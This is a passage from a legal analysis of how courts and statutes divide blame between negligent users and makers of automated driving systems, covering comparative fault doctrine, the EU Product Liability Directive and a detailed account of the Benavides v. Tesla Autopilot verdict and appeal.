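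Part of this objection is about how the rules are drafted. Britain's 2018 Act lets an insurer limit or refuse payment if someone altered the software without permission or failed to install a required update. It also denies compensation to the person in charge of the car if the accident happened solely because they negligently let it drive itself at the wrong time. Widen and Koopman's rules would reduce a reckless user's claim through comparative fault.

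The hard case is when an innocent third party is harmed and the driver, who was mostly to blame, has no money. The victim, the company or, through insurance, every driver must then bear a loss they didn't deserve. Most countries already accept some version of this through compulsory car insurance, which makes careful drivers contribute to the cost of careless ones. A company's case for refusing to pay is strongest when it had already fitted the safeguards a careful maker would fit.

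### Delaying useful features

The other worry, that fear of lawsuits will keep life-saving technology off the road, is weaker than it looks for driver assistance, because automated steering is not what saves lives. Koopman told Congress that the documented safety benefits come from features such as automatic emergency braking. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites an analysis by Noah Goodall estimating that, after adjustment, early adopters of one automation feature had 11% more crashes with it on than off. Koopman and Widen's proposal also leaves emergency braking in conventional mode, where the human still owes the duty of care, so it gives makers no new reason to withhold that feature.

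When Koopman testified in 2023, robotaxi companies had driven a few million miles each, too few to show whether their cars killed fewer people than human drivers did. Waymo has since reported far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over more than 100 million driverless miles. If a liability rule delayed cars like these by several years, people would die in crashes that the cars might have prevented.

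But uncertainty about liability can also cause delay. *Grounding the case for a European approach* (Bertolini and Riccaboni, 2020) argues that Europe's existing framework holds back innovation, and that naming a single responsible party in advance would be better. Koopman makes a similar point about regulation, noting that Mercedes launched its Level 3 system in Europe before America because Europe had a rule under which it could certify the car first. However, Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) opposed bills that would assign liability for automated vehicles' defects and negligent driving, calling the change premature and unnecessary for safety.

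A company's willingness to accept liability may also be a useful sign of how much it trusts its system. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* argues that a company confident in its driving system will accept liability for it, while one that is bluffing will look for reasons not to, and it counts Waymo among the companies that accept. Waymo has still expanded, but it has the backing of Google's parent company, and a smaller firm might not survive its first large verdict.

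## Dividing the loss by degree of fault in law

Under comparative fault, a court divides the loss between the user and the maker according to how careless each was. For more than a century, English and American courts mostly refused to do this.

### From a complete bar to percentages

Lawyers usually trace the refusal to divide the loss to *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809). A man repairing his house in Derby had put a pole across part of the road. Another man left a nearby pub at dusk, rode off at speed and hit it. There was no evidence that he was drunk, but he lost his case because there was still enough light to see the pole from 100 yards away and he had not taken ordinary care. The rule that grew out of the case, contributory negligence, barred an injured person's whole claim if their own fault had helped to cause the injury even slightly. Under this rule, a driver who was 5% to blame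 for a crash, for glancing at a phone, would recover nothing from a carmaker that was 95% to blame.

Courts later softened the rule for claimants whose opponent had the last opportunity to prevent the harm. In *Davies v. Mann* (1842), the owner of a donkey had tied its front feet together and left it to graze on a public road, where a wagon ran it over. The owner won because the wagon driver could have avoided the animal with ordinary care. American lawyers call this exception "last clear chance". The exception moved the whole loss from one side to the other without dividing it.

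The last clear chance exception would be awkward to apply to a drunk driver using driver assistance. His lawyer could say that he was too drunk to brake but the car could, so the maker's system had the last chance to avoid the crash. The maker's lawyer would answer that the driver's duty to watch the road lasted until impact. Because the car and the driver were both responsible during the same few seconds, neither clearly had the last chance.

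In November 1968 Nga Li turned left across three lanes of oncoming traffic in Los Angeles to reach a service station. A taxi going about 30 mph passed a yellow light and hit her car. The trial judge found both drivers negligent, and because the law barred negligent claimants from recovering anything, Li got nothing. In *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (1975), the Supreme Court of California abandoned this bar, reasoning that if liability depends on fault, the extent of the fault should decide the extent of the liability. Twenty-five states had already made the change by statute, and Florida's highest court had made it in 1973. The judges also noted that jurors often ignored the bar and reduced the award, which divided the loss haphazardly. They also abolished the last clear chance doctrine, which had exempted some careless claimants from the bar, because those claimants could now recover part of their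 loss.

Opponents warned that jurors would struggle to turn hard facts into percentages. The judges conceded that jurors might average their guesses, but thought guidelines and detailed verdict forms would help. A few American jurisdictions, including Virginia and Maryland, still apply the complete bar.

### Pure and modified rules

California adopted the "pure" form of comparative fault, which reduces a claimant's damages by their percentage of fault but lets them recover the rest even if they were mostly to blame. Most states use a "modified" form, which bars recovery once the claimant's share of fault reaches a threshold. Under a 50% bar, a claimant who is 50% at fault gets nothing. Under a 51% bar, that claimant recovers half, and only someone more than 50% at fault gets nothing.

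Suppose a user suffers a $1 million loss in a crash, and a jury puts 60% of the fault on him and 40% on the maker. He recovers $400,000 under the pure rule and nothing under the old bar or a 51% bar. The table shows what he would recover if the jury had divided the fault differently.

| User's share of fault | Complete bar | Pure rule | 50% bar | 51% bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
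| 49% | $0 | $510,000 | $510,000 | $510,000 |
| 50% | $0 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| 60% | $0 | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |

Under a 51% bar, a user with a $1 million loss recovers $500,000 if he is 50% at fault and nothing if he is 51% at fault. The Supreme Court of California rejected the modified form partly because of such jumps. It pointed to Wisconsin, where claimants and defendants had fought many appeals over whether the claimant's negligence equalled the defendant's. Supporters of a threshold argue that the person more at fault shouldn't collect from the person less at fault. That argument is most persuasive when the claimant was drunk, and the threshold also makes such claims much easier to defend against. The maker can defeat the claim by persuading the jury that the drunk user was slightly more to blame than it was, without having to show that he alone caused the crash.

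Florida used the pure rule for fifty years, although from 1999 it denied damages to claimants whose drunkenness made them more than 50% at fault. In 2023 its legislature added a 51% bar for most negligence and product claims, which remains in the statute (Florida Senate, *Comparative fault*, 2026).

### When the user cannot pay

Now suppose the $1 million loss falls on a third party, such as the family of the woman in the broken-down car. The jury still puts 60% of the fault on the user and 40% on the maker, but the user has no money or insurance. The thresholds no longer matter because the woman did nothing wrong, so the result depends on whether liability is several or joint.

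Under several liability, each party pays only its own percentage. The maker pays $400,000, and the family never recovers the other $600,000 because the user can't pay it. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the full $1 million from the maker, who may then claim $600,000 from the user but won't be able to collect it. Several liability would give the family as much only if the maker were 100% at fault. For victims like these, the choice between the two rules can matter more than how the jury divides the blame.

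The case for joint liability is that the maker's fault helped to cause the whole loss, and that if someone must bear the user's share, it should not be the person who did nothing wrong. The objection is that a company barely at fault may have to pay nearly everything. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987), a woman's fiancé drove into the back of her car on a miniature racetrack at the park and injured her. The jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney. Florida's Supreme Court upheld an order that Disney pay 86% of her damages.

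Florida has since replaced joint liability with several liability in most cases. Its statute also lets a defendant assign fault to someone who is not in court, such as a driver who has settled or the bar that served him. The defendant must normally identify that person beforehand and must prove their fault at trial. Any fault the jury assigns to an absent person reduces what the victim collects from the defendant. Florida law governed the *Benavides* trial, so Tesla owed only its percentage of the compensatory damages.

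Other states have compromised. In California, each defendant is liable for all the economic loss, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only for its own percentage of the rest, such as pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the $1 million were economic loss, the maker would pay that plus 40% of the remaining $400,000, or $760,000 in all. In Texas, a defendant normally owes the full amount only if it was more than 50% responsible, so the maker would pay $400,000.

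### How a jury arrives at a percentage

American courts often take guidance from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000), which lists two factors for dividing responsibility. The first is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including whether they knew of the risk, were indifferent to it or intended the harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm.

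British judges do much the same. The Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 allows a court to reduce an injured person's damages to the extent it thinks just and equitable, given that person's share of responsibility for the damage. Judges consider how blameworthy each side was and the "causal potency" of each side's conduct, meaning how strongly it contributed to the harm. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a 13-year-old girl stepped out from behind her school minibus on a Scottish road and was hit by a car travelling at about 50 mph. The trial judge put 90% of the responsibility on her. On the same facts, the appeal court reduced her share to 70%, and the UK Supreme Court, by three votes to two, reduced it to 50%. Lord Reed, who wrote for the majority, accepted that nobody can measure blameworthiness and causal potency precisely and that judges may reasonably differ.

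Awareness of the risk would count strongly against the Philadelphia driver. She had been drinking, and if the NTSB's inference is right, she held her phone where the car would not detect the distraction. Ford also knew of a risk, because it had chosen to let its cruise control ignore some stopped cars at high speed, but it had a safety reason. The causal connection between the driver's conduct and the crash is also strong, because an attentive driver would have had time to stop. Ford's causal role is harder to judge, because nobody has shown that a different design would have saved the two people who died.

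A driver can also be negligent without having caused the crash. In the *Molander* trial, the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that no driver could have made the car swerve as it did. If that had been true, even a reckless amount of drinking would have played no part in the crash, and the jury should not have assigned the driver any percentage of fault for it. Jurors may find this hard to accept once they have heard about the drinking, which is why lawyers fight over whether to let them hear it.

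### Comparing a user's fault with a defect that needs no fault

Dividing a loss by fault is simplest when both sides were careless. Under strict liability, a jury must weigh a user's carelessness against a defect in a product whose maker may have done nothing wrong.

The leading American case began on October 31, 1970, when Kirk Daly hit the metal divider of a Los Angeles freeway at between 50 and 70 mph. His door came open, and he fell out and died. Both sides agreed that he would probably have suffered only minor injuries if he had stayed in the car. His widow and children sued General Motors, claiming that the divider had pressed an exposed button on the door handle. The company told the jury that Daly had been drunk and had used neither his seat belt nor the door lock, and the jury found in its favour.

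In *Daly v. General Motors Corp* (1978), the Supreme Court of California overturned that verdict. Under the rules in force at the trial, a user's ordinary carelessness was no defence to strict liability, but the jurors could well have rejected the whole claim because of Daly's drinking. The court ruled that in future trials, juries should compare the user's fault with the defect and reduce the damages accordingly.

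Opponents had objected that a user's carelessness and a product's defect are too different to compare. The judges partly agreed. They wrote that the jury compares one party's conduct with another party's product, so "equitable apportionment or allocation of loss" would be a more accurate name than "comparative fault". But they thought the comparison didn't undermine the purposes of strict liability, because the user still doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless and loses only the part of the damages that his own carelessness explains.

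The judges were also confident that jurors could divide the loss this way. Under maritime law, shipowners were liable without fault for injuries caused by unseaworthy ships, and for decades juries had reduced sailors' damages for their own negligence without serious difficulty. The judges described a verdict form from those cases. The jurors first decide whether the ship's condition was a cause of the injury, then whether the sailor's negligence was. If both were, they give the sailor's share as a percentage. They then state the total damages without reducing them for his negligence, and the court subtracts his share.

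*Daly* also changed the effect of a warning. Before that, a California user who knowingly and unreasonably accepted a product's danger lost a strict liability claim entirely, which, as the judges noted, gave companies a perverse reason to make defects obvious. Since *Daly*, accepting a danger this way only reduces the damages. A carmaker that had clearly warned drivers about stopped cars could therefore use the warning to increase a driver's share of the fault, but not to end the case.

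The judges were less convincing about incentives. Opponents feared that makers would take less care if careless users bore part of the loss. The judges replied that a maker can't assume the injured person will have been careless, so it must still design for innocent users. That is true of door latches, but a driver monitor mainly protects drivers who aren't paying attention, and comparative fault reduces those drivers' damages. A maker's financial reason to fit a good monitor may therefore depend largely on what it owes to the other people those drivers injure. Justice Stanley Mosk dissented, calling the decision a retreat from the consumer protection that the court had pioneered.

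Later the same year, in *Safeway Stores v. Nest-Kart*, the Supreme Court of California also approved dividing a loss by percentages between two wrongdoers when one of them was strictly liable. If a carmaker and a drunk driver together injure a stranger in California, a jury can therefore divide the loss between them, even if the carmaker is liable only for a defect.

### Safeguards that exist because users fail

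Some safety features, such as seat belts and emergency braking, are useful only after someone has made a mistake. It can seem odd to let a maker reduce its liability for a failed safeguard by pointing to the mistake that the safeguard was designed for.

Florida's highest court accepted this argument in a case against Ford. A 15-year-old boy, allegedly drunk, was speeding when he drove into a tree, and the car caught fire. He and one passenger died. Another passenger, Clifford Harris, also 15, lost three limbs. Harris and his mother, Karen D'Amario, sued Ford, claiming that a faulty switch had kept fuel pumping after the impact. They sought damages only for the effects of the defect, not for the collision. Ford replied that the switch had worked and that the crash itself had started an oil fire. Jurors learned that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14, and they found for Ford.

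The Supreme Court of Florida held in *Karen D'amario v. Ford Motor Company* (2001) that jurors should not ordinarily compare the driver's fault with the maker's when a vehicle defect adds to the injuries from a crash. The maker is liable only for the additional injuries that its defect caused, so the law takes the first collision as given, whoever was to blame for it. The judges compared the maker to a doctor, who can't reduce the damages for bad treatment by pointing out that the patient caused the original injury. They cited a Florida appeal court ruling about a man who died in hospital after a suicide attempt, which held that the attempt could not reduce the liability of the doctor and hospital for negligent care.

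A family suing a chatbot company over a suicide could borrow that reasoning, since a chatbot's self-harm safeguards exist for people who are already in danger. The analogy is imperfect because the patient's own actions were over when the doctors began treating him, whereas a chatbot user keeps making choices during and after the conversation.

Courts in most states that had considered the issue let jurors weigh fault for the crash. A Delaware judge gave two main reasons for doing so in a case that the Florida judges discussed at length. The first was that jurors often can't separate the injuries caused by the crash from those caused by the defect. The second was that if the first collision didn't count as a cause of the additional injuries, another driver who had negligently caused that collision would escape liability for them. Robert Reichert, a legal commentator, had argued that jurors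 should not weigh fault for the crash, because the maker never causes the crash in these cases and would always have someone else to blame.

Florida's legislature sided with the majority in 2011 and passed a law expressly to overrule *D'Amario*. Jurors must now consider the fault of everyone who contributed to the accident, including fault for the first collision. Suppose a defect causes burns with damages of $10 million, and a jury puts 70% of the fault on a drunk driver and 30% on the maker. The maker would ordinarily have owed an injured passenger the full $10 million under *D'Amario*, but owes $3 million under the statute. If the burned person is the drunk driver, he would have recovered $10 million under *D'Amario*, $3 million under the 2011 law, and nothing since 2023.

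D'Amario and her son, and the family in a second case decided at the same time, also argued that drunk driving was an intentional wrong. Florida's apportionment statute does not cover intentional wrongs, so this would have stopped the carmakers from shifting blame to the drunk drivers. The court rejected the argument because an intentional wrong requires a deliberate wish to injure or substantial certainty that injury will follow. In Florida, then, a drunk driver's fault is the kind that can be compared with a company's negligence.

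The reasoning in *D'Amario* suits some AI safeguards better than others. Automatic braking that slows a car before an unavoidable crash is similar to a seat belt, since it reduces the injuries. A driver monitor is meant to prevent the crash, so if it fails, there may be no separate set of injuries to attribute to the maker.

### Misuse and foreseeable misuse

A company that pleads misuse may be arguing that its product was not defective, because it was safe for every use the company had to plan for, or that the misuse rather than a defect caused the harm. If a court accepts either argument, the claim fails. The company may also be arguing only that the user was careless, in which case comparative fault reduces the damages without ending the claim.

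Courts have disagreed about which of these describes a drunk driver. The *Daly* judges cited a 1974 Oklahoma decision, *Kirkland v. General Motors*, in which the court treated driving while intoxicated as misuse that barred recovery. The *Daly* judges would not let General Motors treat an unfastened seat belt the same way, since this would have restored the complete bar. The Supreme Court of Texas had already decided in 1977 that misuse would reduce recovery by a percentage.

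Users usually reply that the company should have foreseen the misuse. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that carmakers must design with collisions in mind, including those caused by the user, because collisions are foreseeable and "statistically inevitable". Drunk use of driver assistance is foreseeable in the same way, and judging by OpenAI's figures, conversations about suicide with ChatGPT are too.

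More elaborate misuse can become foreseeable too. In 2018 the US road safety regulator told the seller of the "Autopilot Buddy" to stop selling it. The device was a weight that attached to a Tesla's steering wheel and silenced the reminders to hold the wheel. After that, Tesla could not plausibly claim not to know that drivers would try to get around the reminders.

Foreseeable misuse does not automatically defeat a user's claim, but the user can still be at fault. A jury can find that a company should have expected drivers to fix weights to the steering wheel and still assign most of the fault to a driver who did it. In a state with a 51% bar, that driver would recover nothing, just as if the misuse were a complete defence.

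### When a cause is too weak to count

Jurors divide responsibility only among people whose conduct legally caused the harm, and an appeals court can decide that someone the jury blamed did not legally cause it. The Supreme Court of Texas did so in 2025 in *Werner Enterprises, Inc. and Shiraz A. Ali v. Jennifer Blake*.

In December 2014 Trey Salinas was driving a pickup on an icy Texas interstate with Jennifer Blake and her three children as passengers. He lost control, crossed a 42-foot grass median and hit an 18-wheeler coming the other way, all in about two seconds. One child died and another became quadriplegic. Shiraz Ali, the trainee driving the truck, was going about 50 mph, below the speed limit, but there was evidence that a safe speed on the ice was no more than 15 mph. The jury put 14% of the responsibility on Ali, 70% on other employees of Werner, the trucking company, and 16%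 on Salinas. It awarded the family more than $89 million.

The judges assumed that Ali had been negligent and that the family would have escaped harm if he had been driving slowly, which made his speed a but-for cause. They still ruled for Werner, because Texas law also requires a negligent act to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning one that ordinary people would regard as responsible for it. In their view, Ali's speed had only put him in the wrong place at the wrong moment. The pickup would also have missed him if he had been driving at 100 mph. They concluded that Salinas's loss of control was the sole proximate cause, so Werner and Ali owed nothing.

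Justice Jane Bland, dissenting in part in *Werner*, agreed that the jury had blamed Werner and Ali too much, but she wanted a new trial at which jurors could divide the responsibility properly. She argued that Ali's speed and Salinas's loss of control had operated together, and that the speed had affected how badly the family was hurt. If Ali had been injured and had sued Salinas, Bland reasoned, Salinas would have been entitled to ask the jury whether Ali's speed had contributed to Ali's injuries. It is hard to see why the same speed should count as a possible cause in one lawsuit and not in the other.

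A carmaker in Texas might now argue that a drunk driver's failure to brake fully explains a crash, and that its system's failure only left the crash possible. The judges in *Werner* gave this argument limited support. They wrote in a footnote that they were comparing only the errors of two drivers, and that a claim about a defective design would need further analysis. Ali's truck also had no role in keeping the pickup on its own side of the road, whereas an emergency braking system is meant to prevent the crash. *Werner* is a bigger threat to claims that rest on more remote causes, such as an advertisement that a driver saw a year before he crashed.

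### The European directive

European law gives a third-party victim more protection than Florida's does. Under Article 13 of the EU's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) on product liability, a third party's act or omission that helped cause the damage does not reduce the maker's liability to the injured person. In the earlier example, if the system was defective, the maker would owe the stopped motorist's family the full $1 million and would have to recover what it could from the drunk driver under national law. If the injured person was at fault, a court may reduce the maker's liability or remove it. Article 13 sets no level of fault at which recovery is barred, so an injured drunk user might recover 40% of his loss in one country and nothing in another.

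The EU's 1985 directive already made the same division between third parties and injured users. The new directive mainly changes which products and harms the law covers and how an injured person can prove a claim. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, a survey by lawyers at the firm Covington, explain that the new directive expressly covers software, including AI, and that people can recover for psychological harm. Makers can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale while the product is still under their control, for example because they failed to supply an update.

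A court may presume that a product was defective if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during "reasonably foreseeable use". The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, treat some misuse as foreseeable, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. They also give the example of an injured person who is at fault for negligently failing to install an update that would have prevented the damage. They do not settle whether drunk use of driver assistance is closer to a lapse of concentration or to an unreasonable misuse.

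The new rules originally covered only products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A correction changed the date to December 8, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a client note from the law firm Reed Smith. A car sold in November 2026 will stay under the old rules even if it crashes in 2030.

The directive also doesn't apply directly, so each of the 27 member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and many were late. In August 2026 Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, with Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia the furthest along. Another seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Austria later published a draft and consulted on it until November 12, but its government had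 still not sent a bill to parliament on December 4, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. In countries that miss the deadline, victims will for now depend on older national laws. These already stop a maker from reducing its liability by blaming a third party, but whether they treat software as a product may be less clear.

The national laws will also differ. The directive gives makers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but member states may depart from it. Freeman and colleagues note that Germany's draft keeps the defence and Finland's omits it. An AI system can make errors that no test available at its release would have revealed, so the maker might owe a crash victim nothing in Germany and the full loss in Finland.

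A victim who can't show that a product was defective must still rely on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that European lawmakers were still divided over bringing AI liability rules back.

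## How a jury divided the blame in Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault for a fatal crash on a distracted driver, George McGee, and 33% on Tesla, whose Autopilot he was using. Juries in earlier Autopilot cases had cleared the company, and Electrek (2026) describes this verdict as the first major win for plaintiffs in a lawsuit over an Autopilot death. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, but Florida law allowed the jury to assign him a share of the fault.

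### The crash

Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. On April 25, 2019, McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road a few miles from his home in Key Largo. Autopilot's cruise control keeps to 45 mph on roads like this one, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering. He dropped his phone and reached down to the floor for it.

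The road ended at a T-junction. While McGee was looking down, the car detected the stop sign, the line painted on the road, the road's edge, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. It hit the side of the Tahoe and pushed it into Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had pulled over to look at the stars. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

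"Oh my God, I wasn't looking," McGee told the emergency operator. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about eleven seconds at his speed, and that nothing had prevented him from stopping.

### The evidence on each side

Tesla could rely on much of McGee's own testimony. He said he had known the car was not self-driving and that reacting to a stop sign was his job, not the car's. Both sides accepted that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash.

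The plaintiffs' two main experts also conceded points. Alan Moore agreed that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and hit the Tahoe even without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without it. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, agreed that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone on that stretch of road in a car without Autopilot. She knew of no study showing that Autopilot drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers.

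The plaintiffs' best evidence came from the three months before the crash. If a driver ignores too many warnings to pay attention, the car turns off automatic steering for the rest of the drive, which Tesla calls a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in that period, or about one every four days. He often got around them by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive, which restored Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout, and one more warning chime would have triggered another. Tesla's systems had recorded the pattern, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

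Tesla said in the manual that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software allowed it on Card Sound Road. Moore said Tesla could have prevented this. The plaintiffs pointed out that Cadillac's system, Super Cruise, already would not run outside the roads it was meant for. Moore also thought Tesla should have disabled automatic steering for a week after three strikeouts.

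McGee's testimony also helped the plaintiffs. He said he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car. He knew that driving was his responsibility, but he seems to have believed that the car would correct some of his mistakes.

In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) counted one audible alert and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before impact. But according to the facts in Bloom's order, a message appeared about 66 seconds before the crash that the cruise control would not brake, and McGee then received no further warning until Autopilot switched itself off, with a visual alert, 1.65 seconds before impact. Most of the warnings Tesla counted must therefore have come more than a minute before the crash, well before the car detected the Tahoe.

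### Why the judge let a jury decide

Before the trial, Tesla asked Bloom for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. A judge deciding such a request must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the party opposing it, so Bloom's reasoning shows what a jury was allowed to find rather than her own view of the facts.

Florida has two tests for a defective design. A product is defective under the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. It is defective under the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and not using that design made the product unreasonably dangerous. Tesla said it met the industry standards of 2019, when the guidance for Level 2 systems left drivers to decide where to use them. In its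 view, the plaintiffs were complaining that Autopilot "does not prevent drivers from being irresponsible". Judge Bloom thought a jury could find otherwise, because there was evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent and that Tesla let them use it in places where the company knew the technology was unlikely to succeed.

Tesla argued that McGee's admissions showed that he was the only cause of the crash. Bloom replied that in Florida a defect doesn't have to be the sole cause of an injury, or even the main one, as long as it was a substantial factor. The experts thought that with better safeguards McGee would probably have been paying more attention. No design could guarantee that he would have left his phone alone, but Bloom held that the plaintiffs did not have to prove with certainty that he would have.

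This is the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case because it depends on what McGee would have done in a different car. But it has some basis, since a driver who has to steer has more reason to look up, and McGee's three months of driving showed how he behaved when the car steered for him.

Foreseeability mattered because an extraordinary act by McGee might have broken the link between Tesla's design and the crash. The plaintiffs said only something "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre" would do that, and a driver reaching for a phone is none of these. Bloom treated over-reliance on Autopilot as a foreseeable danger that Tesla could have reduced. The theory in *Benavides* was that Autopilot had encouraged McGee's lapse, whereas in *Werner* the truck driver's speed had done nothing to make the other driver lose control.

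Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn of an obvious danger, since every driver knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. Bloom thought the relevant question was whether it was obvious that relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was dangerous, and Tesla's own surveys indicated that many consumers thought the name meant a car could drive itself. She compared McGee to a captain who is responsible for the voyage but thinks his first mate can safely take over.

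The judge dismissed the claims that the car had a manufacturing defect and that Tesla had negligently misrepresented what Autopilot could do. The misrepresentation claim failed because Florida requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and Benavides Leon and Angulo had never relied on anything Tesla said. A bystander therefore can't bring this kind of claim over an advertisement that misled the driver, although Tesla's statements could still be evidence that the danger was not obvious.

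### How 33% became $243 million

The jury first decided the plaintiffs' total losses, without reducing them for anyone's fault. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury awarded $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents for their pain and suffering. It put Angulo's damages at $70 million. Under Florida's rule of several liability, Tesla was then liable only for its own percentage of the total.

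| | Full amount | What Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents, through her estate | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| All compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

The amounts in the last column match those in a news report, *Benavides v. Tesla*. McGee's share is the other 67% of the compensatory damages, about $86.4 million, but the plaintiffs can collect from him only what he agreed to pay in the settlement. If Florida still had joint and several liability, they could have sought most or all of his share from Tesla.

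The $200 million in punitive damages is not divided because it is meant to punish Tesla for its own conduct and to deter Tesla and others from repeating it. It makes sense to split compensatory damages because they repay a loss that two parties helped to cause. If Tesla's conduct was reckless, the jury's finding that McGee was mostly to blame does not make it any less reckless.

The punitive award made up more than four-fifths of the judgment. Before the trial, Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune reported. Without punitive damages, Tesla would have owed less than that offer.

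To win punitive damages, the plaintiffs needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In car design cases, Florida's courts require a disregard for human life comparable to manslaughter. Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages because federal crash investigators had recommended limiting systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for, and Tesla had not done so despite evidence that it could. A state appeals court had ruled out punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, in February 2025. Bloom said that case had reached the appeals court at an earlier stage of litigation, apparently without evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it.

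### The judge upholds the verdict

Tesla filed a 71-page motion on August 29, 2025, asking Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause, and that if it had to bear any share, McGee's should have been "much closer to 100% than 67%". It pointed out that his hands had been on the wheel and his foot on the accelerator for at least the last twenty seconds, so he would have seemed to be in control of the car even with a better monitor. That is a fair point about a monitor that checks only for hands on the wheel, as the car's did, but it is weaker against the plaintiffs' argument that Tesla should have used a camera to watch the driver.

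Bloom denied the motion in a ruling made public on February 20, 2026. She found that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). A judge can uphold a division of fault if the evidence reasonably supports it, even if she would have chosen a number other than 33%.

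### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858). On July 9, 2026, several groups filed briefs supporting the company. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber, two other business groups and an insurers' association argue that manufacturers don't have to add features that are not standard in the industry. They say that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, that ordinary buyers would not have expected a car to override a driver who was accelerating, and that braking for objects outside the lane would cause false alarms and rear-end collisions.

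These points are strong against the claim that the car should have braked, since Tesla had designed its emergency braking to avoid hitting vehicles ahead in the same lane, and neither expert had definitively said that it should have worked here. They are weaker against the claim that Autopilot should not have been available on that road, which required only that the car prevent drivers from turning the feature on there. Florida's standard for a design is the "state of the art of scientific and technical knowledge" when the product was made, and Super Cruise is evidence that the restriction was technically possible by then, even if most makers had not adopted it.

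The Chamber and its allies also warn of an "innovation tax". If a company that offers one safety feature can be liable for not offering more, it may prefer to offer none. The plaintiffs answered a version of this argument before the trial by saying they did not want "a perfect car", only a much less deadly one. The argument is also weaker if Autopilot is not a safety feature. Tesla told owners in the manual that the cruise control was for "comfort and convenience", not for avoiding collisions. Restricting where drivers can use a convenience feature does not obviously make anyone less safe.

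Much of the dispute is about the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a company with a minority share of the fault can still have been reckless. Tesla makes a more promising argument that a federal court applying Florida law must follow *Banner*, a state appeals court decision, because the facts are nearly identical. The outcome may therefore depend on whether the evidence in Miami was different.

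Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Florida's statute sets that cap for most cases, but its effect depends on which compensatory figure the court uses. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, so the punitive award would be within the limit. Three times Tesla's $42.57 million share is about $128 million, so the court would have to cut the punitive award by roughly $72 million.

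Tesla argues for the second figure. If Tesla is right, the division of fault also affects the punishment. Each percentage point of fault that the jury moved from Tesla to McGee would take $1.29 million off the compensatory damages Tesla owes and $3.87 million off the cap on punitive damages. This would be an odd way to set a punishment, since a worse driver would not make Tesla's design any less reckless. But a cap based on what the defendant has to pay is easy to apply, and it prevents a company with a small share of the fault from being punished in proportion to the whole loss.

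Tesla has also argued that the compensatory damages are too high and that the Constitution limits the punitive damages to the compensatory amount Tesla owes. In its motion, it asked Bloom to reduce the compensatory damages to no more than $69 million before dividing the fault, which would leave about $23 million for Tesla to pay. If the appeals court accepted both arguments and kept the jury's percentages, the judgment would fall from $243 million to about $46 million.

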